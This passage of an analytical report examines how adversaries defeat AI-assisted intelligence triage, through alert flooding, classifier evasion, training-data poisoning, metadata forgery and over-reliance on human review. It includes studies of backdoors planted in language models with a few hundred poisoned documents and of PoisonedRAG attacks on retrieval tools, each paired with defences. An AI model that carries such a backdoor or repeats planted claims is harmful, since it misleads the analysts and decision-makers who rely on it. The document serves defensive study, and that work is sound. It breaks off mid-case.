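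Tedesco and Aickelin also replayed a recorded flood that lasted 80 seconds. Their detector produced 300,299 alerts without a limit and 109 with a quota of about one alert a second for that type of attack. Adding staff would have been a poor alternative, because a team's capacity grows at best in proportion to its size, and a flood can easily grow faster. But a quota that discards everything above the limit can also discard a real attack of the same type.

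Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, worried less about Stick than about subtler attacks of the same kind. They expected competent administrators to recognise a flood of hundreds of alarms and find countermeasures. A smaller number of well-chosen false alarms can mask a real attack, make an innocent party look guilty, or teach staff to ignore a particular alarm before a real attack triggers it. They built a tool that could set off nearly all of Snort's alarms, but did not release it. They found it difficult to tell whether attackers were already exploiting the weakness, so these papers show that the method worked in tests but not how often anyone used it.

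### War footage in 2025 and 2026

Floods of fake war footage affect open-source intelligence more directly, because its collectors use the same platforms as the public. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in 2025, both sides released AI-generated images and video, according to Small Wars Journal. Iran posted fake scenes of missile strikes on Tel Aviv, and Israel posted fake scenes of protests in Tehran. Ihme writes that the volume takes up analysts' time and that useful material gets lost in it.

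The problem grew after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The CNN article *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* (Dale, 2026) reported that new fakes were appearing far faster than fact-checkers could debunk them, and that AI-generated ones had drawn tens of millions of views in less than two weeks. There may have been far fewer distinct fakes than this suggests. *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites a New York Times count of just over 110 unique AI-generated posts in two weeks. The newspaper surely missed some, but 110 is about eight a day, which a small team could examine. Much of the load on a collection system probably comes from reposts and edited versions of the same clips rather than from new decoys.

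GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* cites Clemson University researchers who found at least 62 accounts affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, most of them on X. The accounts on X had produced 59,403 original posts, but that figure covers all their posts, whether false or not. None of these counts shows how many fakes an intelligence agency's triage flagged, or what its analysts missed while reading them.

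### Intent and volume

Most of the people behind the war footage seem to have wanted an audience. WTOP News' *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026) describes pro-Iran accounts that exaggerated the damage done by Iranian strikes, and a Russia-aligned network called Operation Overload that impersonated intelligence agencies and news outlets. One of its posts, apparently meant to frighten people, was a false warning attributed to Israeli intelligence that told Israelis in Germany and the United States to be careful in public or stay at home. A pipeline that watches for official warnings might flag such a post, so propaganda can act as a decoy even if its makers never considered how intelligence is triaged.

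Others wanted clicks or money. NewsGhana's *AI Fake War Videos Flood Social Media as Iran Conflict Escalates* reports that X traced 31 hacked accounts to a single operator in Pakistan, who had renamed them "Iran War Monitor" or something similar the day before the war began. X threatened to cut off advertising revenue for users who repeatedly post unlabelled AI footage of the conflict. Dale notes that the motive behind many fakes is hard to identify.

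Queues that accept reports from anyone, such as a tip line or a software company's inbox for security flaws, can also be flooded. A language model can write a detailed, plausible report in seconds, and a reviewer may need hours to establish that the flaw does not exist. Someone who submits fifty of these reports in the hope of a reward is not trying to overload the reviewers, but the reviewers still have to read them in case one is genuine.

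The sender's motive doesn't change the formula, because a decoy takes up an analyst's time whoever sent it, but it does affect what the defender should expect next. People who post fakes for money may stop when the money stops, whereas an adversary who wants to blind an agency will change the decoys when the filter changes and send the most when it has something to hide. A surge alone is weak evidence of such a plan, since a war also produces a surge of real posts. Better evidence would be material that closely matches the filter's rules, as Stick's traffic did, or a flood aimed at reviewers in a channel the public never sees.

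## How can an adversary bias the classifier?

Flooding overloads the people who use the classifier's output but does not change the classifier. An adversary can also target the classifier's decisions, either by disguising a real item so that triage misses it or by corrupting the training data so that later versions of the classifier make new mistakes. A disguise works immediately but protects only the disguised item, while corrupting the training data takes longer but can hide items that the adversary has not yet made.

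### Hiding a real item behind harmless features

Many simple text classifiers score an item by adding up a weight for each word. The weight is the logarithm of how much more often the word appears in useful items than in useless ones, and triage flags the item if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the caption on the launcher photograph contains "launcher" (+3), "wagon" (+1) and "night" (+0.5). These invented weights total 4.5, above a threshold of 3. If the poster adds six words that are typical of family chat, such as "birthday", at −0.3 each, the total falls to 2.7 and triage no longer flags the post, even though the caption still mentions a launcher.

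Spammers were using this trick more than twenty years ago. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested it on two filters trained on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Spam that gets past a filter is the equivalent of a launcher that triage misses. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Words that were common in ordinary writing but rare in spam worked much better. They estimated that, with the best word list for each filter, adding 112 words would get half of the blocked spam past one filter, and adding 149 would do the same for the other.

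An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words. The attacker starts with a message that the filter accepts and changes it one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The message is then right at the threshold, so the attacker can add dictionary words one by one to see which make the filter accept it again. Using this method against an intelligence agency would again require a substitute classifier.

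The more accurate filter missed 31% less spam than the other at the same false-positive rate, but it was not clearly safer. It gave more words extreme weights, which makes each well-chosen word more effective for an attacker.

Small changes can add up in images too. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard explanation. If an attacker shifts each of n input values by a tiny amount ε in the most damaging direction, and the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by ε × m × n. For a photograph with three million colour values, a shift of 0.001 in each and an average weight of 0.001 would move the score by 3, although nobody would see the difference. The attacker needs the classifier's weights, or those of a good substitute, and control over individual pixels. Someone posting a photograph online has that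 control, but someone painting a vehicle for a satellite to see does not.

In recent tests, text classifiers still missed reworded items. In the flooding test by Shafee and colleagues, the specialised classifier missed 12% of the paraphrased security tweets, compared with about 7% of the original tweets in a separate test, even though some of its training data had been damaged in that one. Nobody chose the paraphrases to escape detection, so a deliberate attempt would probably do better. Shafee and colleagues also list a success rate of 85% to 97% for TextJuggler, a method that finds the words that most influence a classifier's decision and replaces or inserts a few. That range comes from general language tasks, so it is weak evidence about intelligence reports.

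One defence is to retrain often. Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that this worked well, especially when they gave recent examples extra weight, because the new filter learns that spam now contains the padding words. But unlike using a fixed classifier, retraining gives the adversary another chance to influence the training data each round. Another defence is a monotonic classifier, in which an added feature can never lower the score.

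### How the feedback loop moves the boundary

Suppose an adversary posts false reports of launcher movements that all use the phrase "special convoy". Triage flags one because the rest of its wording resembles real reports. An analyst who cannot check it confirms it as useful, and operators add it to the training set with that label. Retraining gives "special convoy" more weight, so the next false report scores higher and is more likely to reach an analyst. Each false report confirmed this way biases the classifier a little further.

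Retraining on the analyst's verdicts can bias the classifier even if every verdict is right. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), trained a filter on messages that were correctly labelled as spam but contained words from the legitimate mail that the attacker wanted to block. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. In an intelligence pipeline, an adversary could post hundreds of dull items that mention a certain railway station. Analysts would correctly reject them, and the retrained classifier would give a lower score to a real report of a launcher at that station.

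This focused attack worked even when the attacker knew only part of the target email. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and tried to block 20 chosen emails, one at a time. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

They also tried to ruin the filter for all mail by sending messages each filled with 90,000 common words. With 101 of these in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were only 1% of the training set, but that figure understates the attacker's effort, because they held roughly three times as much text as all the others combined.

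Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. Before accepting a message for training, it trains one small filter with the message and one without it, then compares their errors on a separate set of 50 messages. It repeats this five times and rejects the message if including it significantly increases the errors. In a small trial, the defence rejected every message from the broad attack and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack, because that attack targets one future email that is not in the comparison set. An agency would have the same difficulty with the railway station unless it already had reports from that station to test on.

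### The Lisbon retraining experiment

Shafee and colleagues tested the feedback loop with decoys from their flooding study. They took 9,402 decoys that had fooled the specialised classifier, labelled them as real security texts and added them to its training data over seven rounds. They summarised the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are.

| Round | Mislabelled texts so far | Real texts missed | Useless texts flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
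|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 500 | 734 | 638 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 921 | 910 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 890 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 1,508 | 1,500 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 7,242 | 750 | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 8,734 | 3,876 | 2,399 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 9,402 | 5,537 | 2,373 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The classifier still performed well in the early rounds. After 4,500 mislabelled texts, its F1 was 0.90, although nearly three in ten of the security-related labels were false (assuming that the training data included all 11,074 real security-related texts). An analyst would hardly notice the fall in recall from 93% to 90%, which at ten useful images a day means about one more missed image every three days. By the end, nearly half of the security-related labels were false and the classifier missed half of the real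 security-related texts.

The error counts for round five don't match the rates beside them. In the other rounds, the counts closely match the recall if the test contained all 11,074 real security texts. With that many texts, 750 misses would mean a recall of 93%, and the stated 77% would require about 2,550 misses. The count of useless texts flagged is also too low for the stated precision. The rates decline steadily from round to round, so the mistake is probably in the counts.

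The size of the fall in recall is also surprising, because a classifier that learns to accept decoys as useful should flag more items of every kind, which would tend to raise recall. Shafee and colleagues suggest that the false labels blurred the classifier's distinction between security texts and other texts, but they did not isolate the cause. Recall fell from 65% to 49% after the last 668 texts were added, a large drop for so few additions. The paper gives only one figure per round, without a range over repeated runs, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

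The experiment assumed that analysts would confirm every decoy, and the expert screening did not test this assumption. If real analysts confirmed one decoy in ten, an adversary would need them to read 45,000 decoys to get 4,500 into the training set. A team that reads 200 items a day would need 225 days to read that many, even if it read nothing else. Review capacity therefore limits this kind of poisoning, except in a pipeline that retrains on flagged items without waiting for an analyst's verdict.

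The obvious defence against a slow decline is a fixed, trusted test set kept separate from the feedback loop. If operators refresh it with recent verdicts, the decoys enter it under the same false labels, and flagging them counts as correct. At the end of the Lisbon experiment, a test set with the same mix of real texts and decoys could have shown a recall of about 72% when the true figure was 49%.

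Operators should also compare each new model with the original one instead of its immediate predecessor. A rule that rejects a new model if F1 falls by more than 0.02 from the previous round would have accepted rounds two and three, which each lowered it by 0.015. However, a fixed test set goes out of date as real reports change, so it needs new items whose labels don't depend on the pipeline.

Provenance rules can keep doubtful items out of the training set. An agency might require confirmation from a second, independent source, limit how many training items can come from one account, or hold new items back for some months. Shafee and colleagues suggest checking an account's age, reputation and posting behaviour, though an adversary can pass those checks with a hijacked account. An item that fails the checks can still go to an analyst. These rules also make the classifier slower to learn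 about new subjects and sources, which are often the ones an agency most wants to follow.

### Backdoors

Poisoning can give a model a backdoor, which is a behaviour it shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model performs normally on other inputs. The worst case for triage would be a phrase that makes the model skip any item containing it, because the adversary could then add that phrase to the caption of anything it wanted to hide.

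Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

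The backdoor in these tests made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, which is easy to measure and would be easy to notice. A smaller set of tests, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German, also suggested that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Anthropic cautioned that the result might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

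Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to what an agency does when it retrains on analysts' verdicts. Fine-tuning is the later, much smaller stage of training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

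*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) shows that the number of poisoned documents needed is not constant for every behaviour. A more complex backdoor mostly failed even with 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.01% of the training text. At the end of training it worked on 0.8% of prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, it worked on 20% of prompts. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 250 and 50,000 documents is large.

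The amount of clean data can matter as well. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes attempts to fine-tune models to answer one named person in German. One model learned this backdoor from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data eventually weakened the effect. With 1,500, the backdoor still worked about half the time at its peak, even among 400,000 clean examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text also depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. An agency therefore can't assume that a large training set will dilute the poison, though 250 poisoned samples won't always be enough for an attack.

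A trusted test set won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger, and Reject On Negative Impact has the same limitation. The remaining defence is to control where the data come from. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their material into a training set, and less by the number of examples they needed. Getting material into public data can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that about $60 was enough to poison 0.01% (some 40,000 images) of LAION-400M, a public collection of image links and captions. The attack works because the content behind a link can change after someone has checked it. Recording a fingerprint of each file at the time of the check would expose the change. But an agency that buys a finished language model usually can't inspect the model's training data, so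 the agency's provenance rules cover only the data it adds.

### Voting over separate partitions

Another defence limits how much any one training item can affect the result. Engineers split the training data into, say, 50 parts and train one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each item to a part based only on its content, so adding an item doesn't move the others. The 50 models then vote on each incoming item.

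Suppose that 38 models vote to flag a photograph and 12 vote against. Each poisoned training item is in only one model's part of the data, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the lead of 26 by two, so the photograph is still flagged by 26 to 24 after 12 changes, and the vote is tied after 13. The decision tolerates 13 poisoned items if a tie keeps the original result, or 12 if it doesn't. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds however cleverly the adversary designs the items. It doesn't show that the original decision was right, and it applies only to this photograph. One flagged by 27 votes to 23 would tolerate at most two poisoned items.

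Even a unanimous vote among 50 models tolerates at most 25 poisoned items, and the first Lisbon round had 500. To guarantee a decision against 250 poisoned documents, an agency would need at least 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the data. Splitting the data this finely is unworkable when real examples are scarce. The NSA had seven known couriers for SKYNET, so at least 43 of 50 models would have had none to learn from.

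Voting may still help against backdoors beyond what the certificate guarantees. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly over 50 parts, each model trains on about five. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few to implant their backdoor, but they did not test voting, so this is an inference. The inference wouldn't apply to the kind of poisoning in the Lisbon experiment, because splitting the data leaves every model with about the same share of false labels.

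Engineers could also assign items to parts by source, so that all items from one account go to the same model. The 38 to 12 vote would then tolerate 13 poisoned accounts instead of 13 poisoned items, no matter how much each account posted. An adversary with hundreds of accounts could still change the result.

### Planting sources for search tools

A chatbot that looks up documents before it answers can repeat a false claim without being retrained. The software searches a collection and gives the language model the few best matches to answer from. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack called PoisonedRAG, which succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. Five can be enough because the model receives only the top matches, so planted documents that take those places keep the genuine ones out. The attacker has to know roughly what the question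 will be.

An adversary can use a network of websites to publish the same claim on the open web under many names, so a search tool may find what look like several independent reports. How much such networks sway chatbots in practice is disputed, and the measured effect depends heavily on which questions testers ask. If only the network has written about a subject, the tool has nothing else to find and the measured effect will be large. For a widely reported event, the effect should be much smaller because genuine articles compete for the same few places in the search results. Intelligence analysts often ask about obscure subjects, such as a depot near a small town, so the larger effect is probably more relevant to them.

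The same material can also influence a model through its training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested this by inserting claims into public discussions in the training text, then measuring how often a model preferred the option that the claims favoured. In a model with 65 million parameters, that rate rose from 55% to 74% when the claims made up 0.1% of the text. Later training to follow instructions removed most of the shift, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. All of these models are far smaller than current chatbots, so the results give little indication of how much of a shift would remain in a chatbot.

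The best defence for a search tool is to trace each claim to its origin, so that fifty copies of one article count as one source. An agency could also limit the tool to vetted sources, but it would lose some early warnings. Shafee and colleagues cite a study of software flaws in which relevant tweets appeared up to 148 days before the entry in the official US vulnerability database.

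## How does false or stale metadata mislead the pipeline?

A classifier labels an item based on its content, but other parts of the pipeline use its metadata, usually through simple rules that treat each field as true. An adversary who changes a field doesn't need to know anything about the classifier.

### What software does with metadata

The launcher photograph's language and location fields determine which desk receives it, a step called routing. Its date and source rating affect its place in the queue, because a new item from a trusted source usually ranks above an old one from an unknown account.

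Software also joins records that share a key, such as a phone number or a ship's identity number. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* mentions one such key for military targets, the "basic encyclopedia" identifier that each potential target has in the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) database. Software treats items with the same account, time and file fingerprint as duplicates and keeps one. Source ratings also depend on metadata, because an agency rates a source by comparing its past reports with later events, and it needs the right names and dates on those reports to do so.

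Forged fields do the most damage to routing, ranking and source ratings. Someone posting a photograph can give a false place, which sends it to the wrong desk, or a false recent date, which moves it up the queue. A post from a hijacked account gets the rating that the account's real owner earned. *Metadata Injection*, a post by Haski for a company that sells a defence, describes the same trick in computer security, where forged cloud tags make AI triage dismiss malicious activity.

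Metadata fields are usually missing for innocent reasons, because many platforms delete a camera's embedded data when someone uploads a picture. Without a location, the pipeline can't apply its routing rule, and without a device number, software can't tell that two photographs came from the same phone. Software often makes this worse by filling in missing fields, for instance by using the upload time in place of the capture time.

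A mismatched field has a correct value attached to the wrong thing, which mainly causes errors when software joins records or removes duplicates. For example, Iranian time is three and a half hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so a post stamped 09:30 in Iranian time and an intercept stamped 06:00 UTC refer to the same moment. If software drops the time zones, a rule that joins events within an hour of each other will keep them apart. Wrongly merging records is worse. If software merges two people who have used the same phone number, everything the agency knows about either person appears to apply to both.

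An outdated field was correct when someone recorded it. Outdated fields can affect every function. For example, an informant may no longer deserve their source rating, or a phone number may now belong to a stranger. These fields are the hardest to catch by comparing fields within a record, because fields that are all ten years old can still be consistent with each other.

### False ship positions

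To prevent collisions, larger ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The messages have no digital signature, so a receiver can't verify who sent them.

Suppose two reports with the same identity number arrive 30 minutes apart and give positions 120 nautical miles from each other. The ship would have had to travel at 240 knots, and few large ships exceed 30. A speed check rejects the pair because at least one position, time or identity is wrong, but it cannot determine which. Software that keeps the newer report will keep a forged one whenever the forger transmits last.

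The check weakens as the gap between reports grows. Covering the same 120 miles in eight hours takes an ordinary speed of 15 knots, so a forger can pass the check by waiting. A longer gap also enlarges the area where the real ship could be. At a top speed of 30 knots, it could be anywhere within 240 miles after eight hours, a circle of about 180,000 square nautical miles. That area quadruples each time the gap doubles.

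A patient forger can fake a ship's track without a gap in the reports. While the real ship stays in port with its transmitter off, the forger can send a false position every half hour, each 7.5 miles beyond the last, which matches a ship travelling at 15 knots. After eight hours, the false track is 120 miles from the real ship and has passed every speed check. If the forger also makes the course and turns realistic, nothing in the track itself will reveal the forgery.

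In June 2021, false AIS tracks in the Black Sea showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa at night and approaching within about two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. USNI News reported at the time that live webcams showed both ships still at the quay in Odesa. HMS Defender did sail close to Crimea a few days later, so the false voyage was not absurd. The same summer, Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with the monitoring groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, described false tracks for nearly a hundred warships and used satellite images to show that some of the ships were elsewhere.

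The webcam was useful because it didn't depend on AIS. Two tracking websites displaying the same feed would have agreed and both been wrong. Far from land, the usual independent sensor is a radar satellite, which detects a metal hull whatever the ship transmits. But it passes over only at intervals, and it shows a vessel's approximate size, not its name. Finding no ship at a reported position is therefore good evidence that the position is false, but finding one is weaker evidence that the reported identity is correct.

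Interference with satellite navigation also produces false positions. It causes a ship's receiver to calculate the wrong position, which the ship then broadcasts without any intent by the crew to deceive. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly a thousand affected ships a day in and around the Gulf. One of them, the tanker Front Eagle, appeared to be on land in Iran two days before it collided with another tanker, the Adalynn, in the Gulf of Oman. The interference is clearer than the cause of the collision, which the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Windward also reported more than a thousand affected ships within about a day of the start of the 2026 war.

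Operators usually notice interference on this scale, because dozens of ships jump to the same impossible place at once. Handling a thousand failed speed checks is harder. If operators loosen the check to keep the queue short, they also let through forged tracks it would normally catch. It may be better to mark every position from the affected area as unreliable until the interference stops, although that leaves operators without reliable positions there just when the area matters most.

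### What a signed photograph proves

Digitally signing AIS messages would stop an outsider from sending them in a warship's name, but it would not have helped the Front Eagle, whose own transmitter would have signed the wrong position. A signature on a photograph can likewise confirm the file's source even when the recorded time or place is wrong.

The main standard for signed metadata records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include software companies and camera makers. It calls these records Content Credentials. When someone takes a picture, a camera that supports the standard records statements about it, such as the device, the time and perhaps the place. It computes a hash of each statement and of the image data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in its input changes. The camera puts the hashes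 in a list, signs the list with a secret key, and attaches everything to the file with a certificate that identifies who holds the key. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed record of each change.

The recipient's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature against the certificate. If someone has altered a pixel, the image hash no longer matches. If they have altered the date, the hash of the statement containing it no longer matches. To hide the change, they would have to replace the list and sign the new one with a key that the recipient trusts.

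A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about this exact image and that neither has changed since, but not that the statements are true. A camera with the wrong clock setting signs the wrong time, and a phone with disrupted satellite positioning signs a false location. The picture can also mislead when every statement is correct. The launcher in a signed photograph may be a plywood decoy, or someone may have pointed the signing camera at a good print of a forgery.

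Cameras can also sign pictures they did not take. In September 2025 a photographer found that the Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure function made this possible, and Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. An agency that had recorded only "credentials valid" for such a picture would have had no reason to check it again. Agencies should therefore also record when they checked a picture and which certificate they relied on.

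Credentials are easy to remove. Many platforms drop them when they compress an upload, a screenshot doesn't include them, and anyone can delete them. The file then looks like the great majority of photographs, which never had any. If 2% of genuine war photographs reached an agency with their credentials intact (an invented figure), a rule that rejected photographs without intact credentials would discard 98% of the genuine ones. A forger who alters a signed photograph would delete the credentials rather than leave them broken. Missing credentials are therefore very weak evidence of forgery. Broken credentials are somewhat stronger evidence, but ordinary editing in a program that doesn't support the standard can also break them.

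The standard lets a publisher hide a watermark in the image, or store a fingerprint of its appearance, so that software can find the original credentials in a database after a platform has removed them. This helps only if the publisher kept a copy of the credentials in the database and the watermark survived compression.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. AP (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. The published accounts describe an outdated record and do not suggest that anyone had tampered with it.

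Counts of the dead differ. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), from the Spanish news agency EFE, lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker, 156 in all. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives the same total from Amnesty International, and Iranian state media's figures of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

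The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, ABC Color reported, so most of the detail comes from anonymous officials. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*, a Greek summary of CNN's reporting, describes three satellite images. In 2013 the school and the base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. In December 2025 dozens of people were playing in the yard.

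A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a remark about them, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and it never reached commanders. Other analysts reviewed the same building several more times in the following years but did not update the database. At least two tools for remarks on imagery have historically lacked a link to that database.

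The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Los Angeles Times also reported that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target and no-strike lists. Relying on one database for both seems to create a weakness that better links to the analysts' tools would not fully remove. A site wrongly recorded as a naval facility would appear on the target list and be missing from the no-strike list, so checking one against the other would not have exposed the mistake.

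Software warned that records were old. CNN's *Senior US military commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases* (2026), published on 7 July, cited three sources who said senior commanders approved some strikes, including the one that hit the school, despite the warnings. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026). The warnings were part of a system for developing targets, and LiFO adds that a senior officer had to approve adding a site to the strike list.

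Analysts had been updating records before the war but did not finish. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises CNN's account that much of the data behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and that analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first. That order makes sense for finding the enemy, since a mobile launcher's position goes out of date within hours. It works badly for protecting civilians, because the people using a fixed building can change before analysts update its record.

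It also meant that a warning about age probably applied to a large share of the list, and a warning on most records does little to help commanders choose between them. The Los Angeles Times describes an effort, begun in 2017, to update several thousand targets in North Korea. Updating the critical information alone took more than a year. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and checking them all at the pace of the North Korea effort would have taken months. But commanders could have left unverified sites off the first day's list, or started the checks with sites that had a fence or a second entrance in recent images.

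Commanders may also order target vetting, an optional review of new imagery and disagreements about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether the vetting took place.

The military also did not follow its usual procedure afterwards. Cohen reported in July, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that nobody had ordered the last stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had received the investigation's report in April.

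### The dispute over AI's part in Minab

Early accounts of the Iran school strike mostly did not blame the software. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, agreed, citing former military officials. The compound was a fixed site that would have come from a list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the mistake, since comparing old and new images or doing a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

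Later reporting gave AI a larger role. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a September Bloomberg report in which officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. According to EconoTimes, a weaker source, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school.

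These accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. People let the record go out of date, and a system that ranked or recommended targets from that record could have passed the error on while working as designed. It is still unclear why staff would wait for Maven to flag old data if, as CNN reported, another part of the targeting process had already done so. Perhaps the warnings appeared in one system and the staff worked in another, or the sources are describing different people. The unpublished investigation may explain this.

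Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, holds the institution responsible. This seems right about why the record was stale. But when staff assume that software checks the age of its data, even if its makers never claimed it did, they create a risk that didn't exist when they had to check the data themselves.

### Keeping the origin and age of each field

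A pipeline should store each field with its origin and the date of the evidence behind it. One "last updated" date for a whole record isn't enough, because correcting a misspelt name would make a ten-year-old judgement look new. The date of the last review can mislead too. Reviewers looked at the building in Minab several times after 2019, but the targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, according to The New York Times as cited by the Los Angeles Times.

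Fields also age at different rates, so each needs its own age limit. A building's coordinates stay correct for decades, but its use can change within a year, and a ship's position can change within minutes. Software that copies a value into another system should copy its age too, because a planner who sees only "naval facility" can't tell that the description is old.

A pipeline should record missing metadata as a separate state from "true" and "false". A photograph without a date should be labelled "date unknown", not given its upload time. When a ship stops transmitting, the area where it could be grows by the hour, so software shouldn't draw a straight line through the gap as if someone had observed that route. A site's absence from a no-strike list may mean only that nobody has checked the site.

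No single editable field should decide an outcome. Before a field moves an item to the top of the queue, hides it from analysts or puts a building on a strike list, the pipeline should look for support from an independent source, as the webcam in Odesa was independent of the AIS feed. The amount of support needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A decision to fire a missile justifies far more checking than triage, where a wrong date may waste a few minutes of an analyst's time. A pipeline can tolerate many such errors in triage, and requiring a second source for every item would use up the review capacity that triage is meant to save. An adversary could also strip fields on purpose to fill the queue of unverified items.

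The rule also applies to the proposed remedies. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might well have flagged the school in Minab. But the public can suggest changes to these maps, and a government that knew of the check could try to have a missile depot listed as a school. An analyst should therefore review any target that doesn't match the map, and the mismatch alone should not remove it from the list.

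## When do human reviewers catch errors, and when do they miss them?

Officials often defend AI-assisted pipelines by saying they keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review the software's output before anyone acts on it. Reviewers can't correct items they never open, and flooding does most of its damage by giving them more items than they can open. Reviewers also misjudge items they do open. In 2026, one such mistake reportedly brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese ship.

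### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September 2026).

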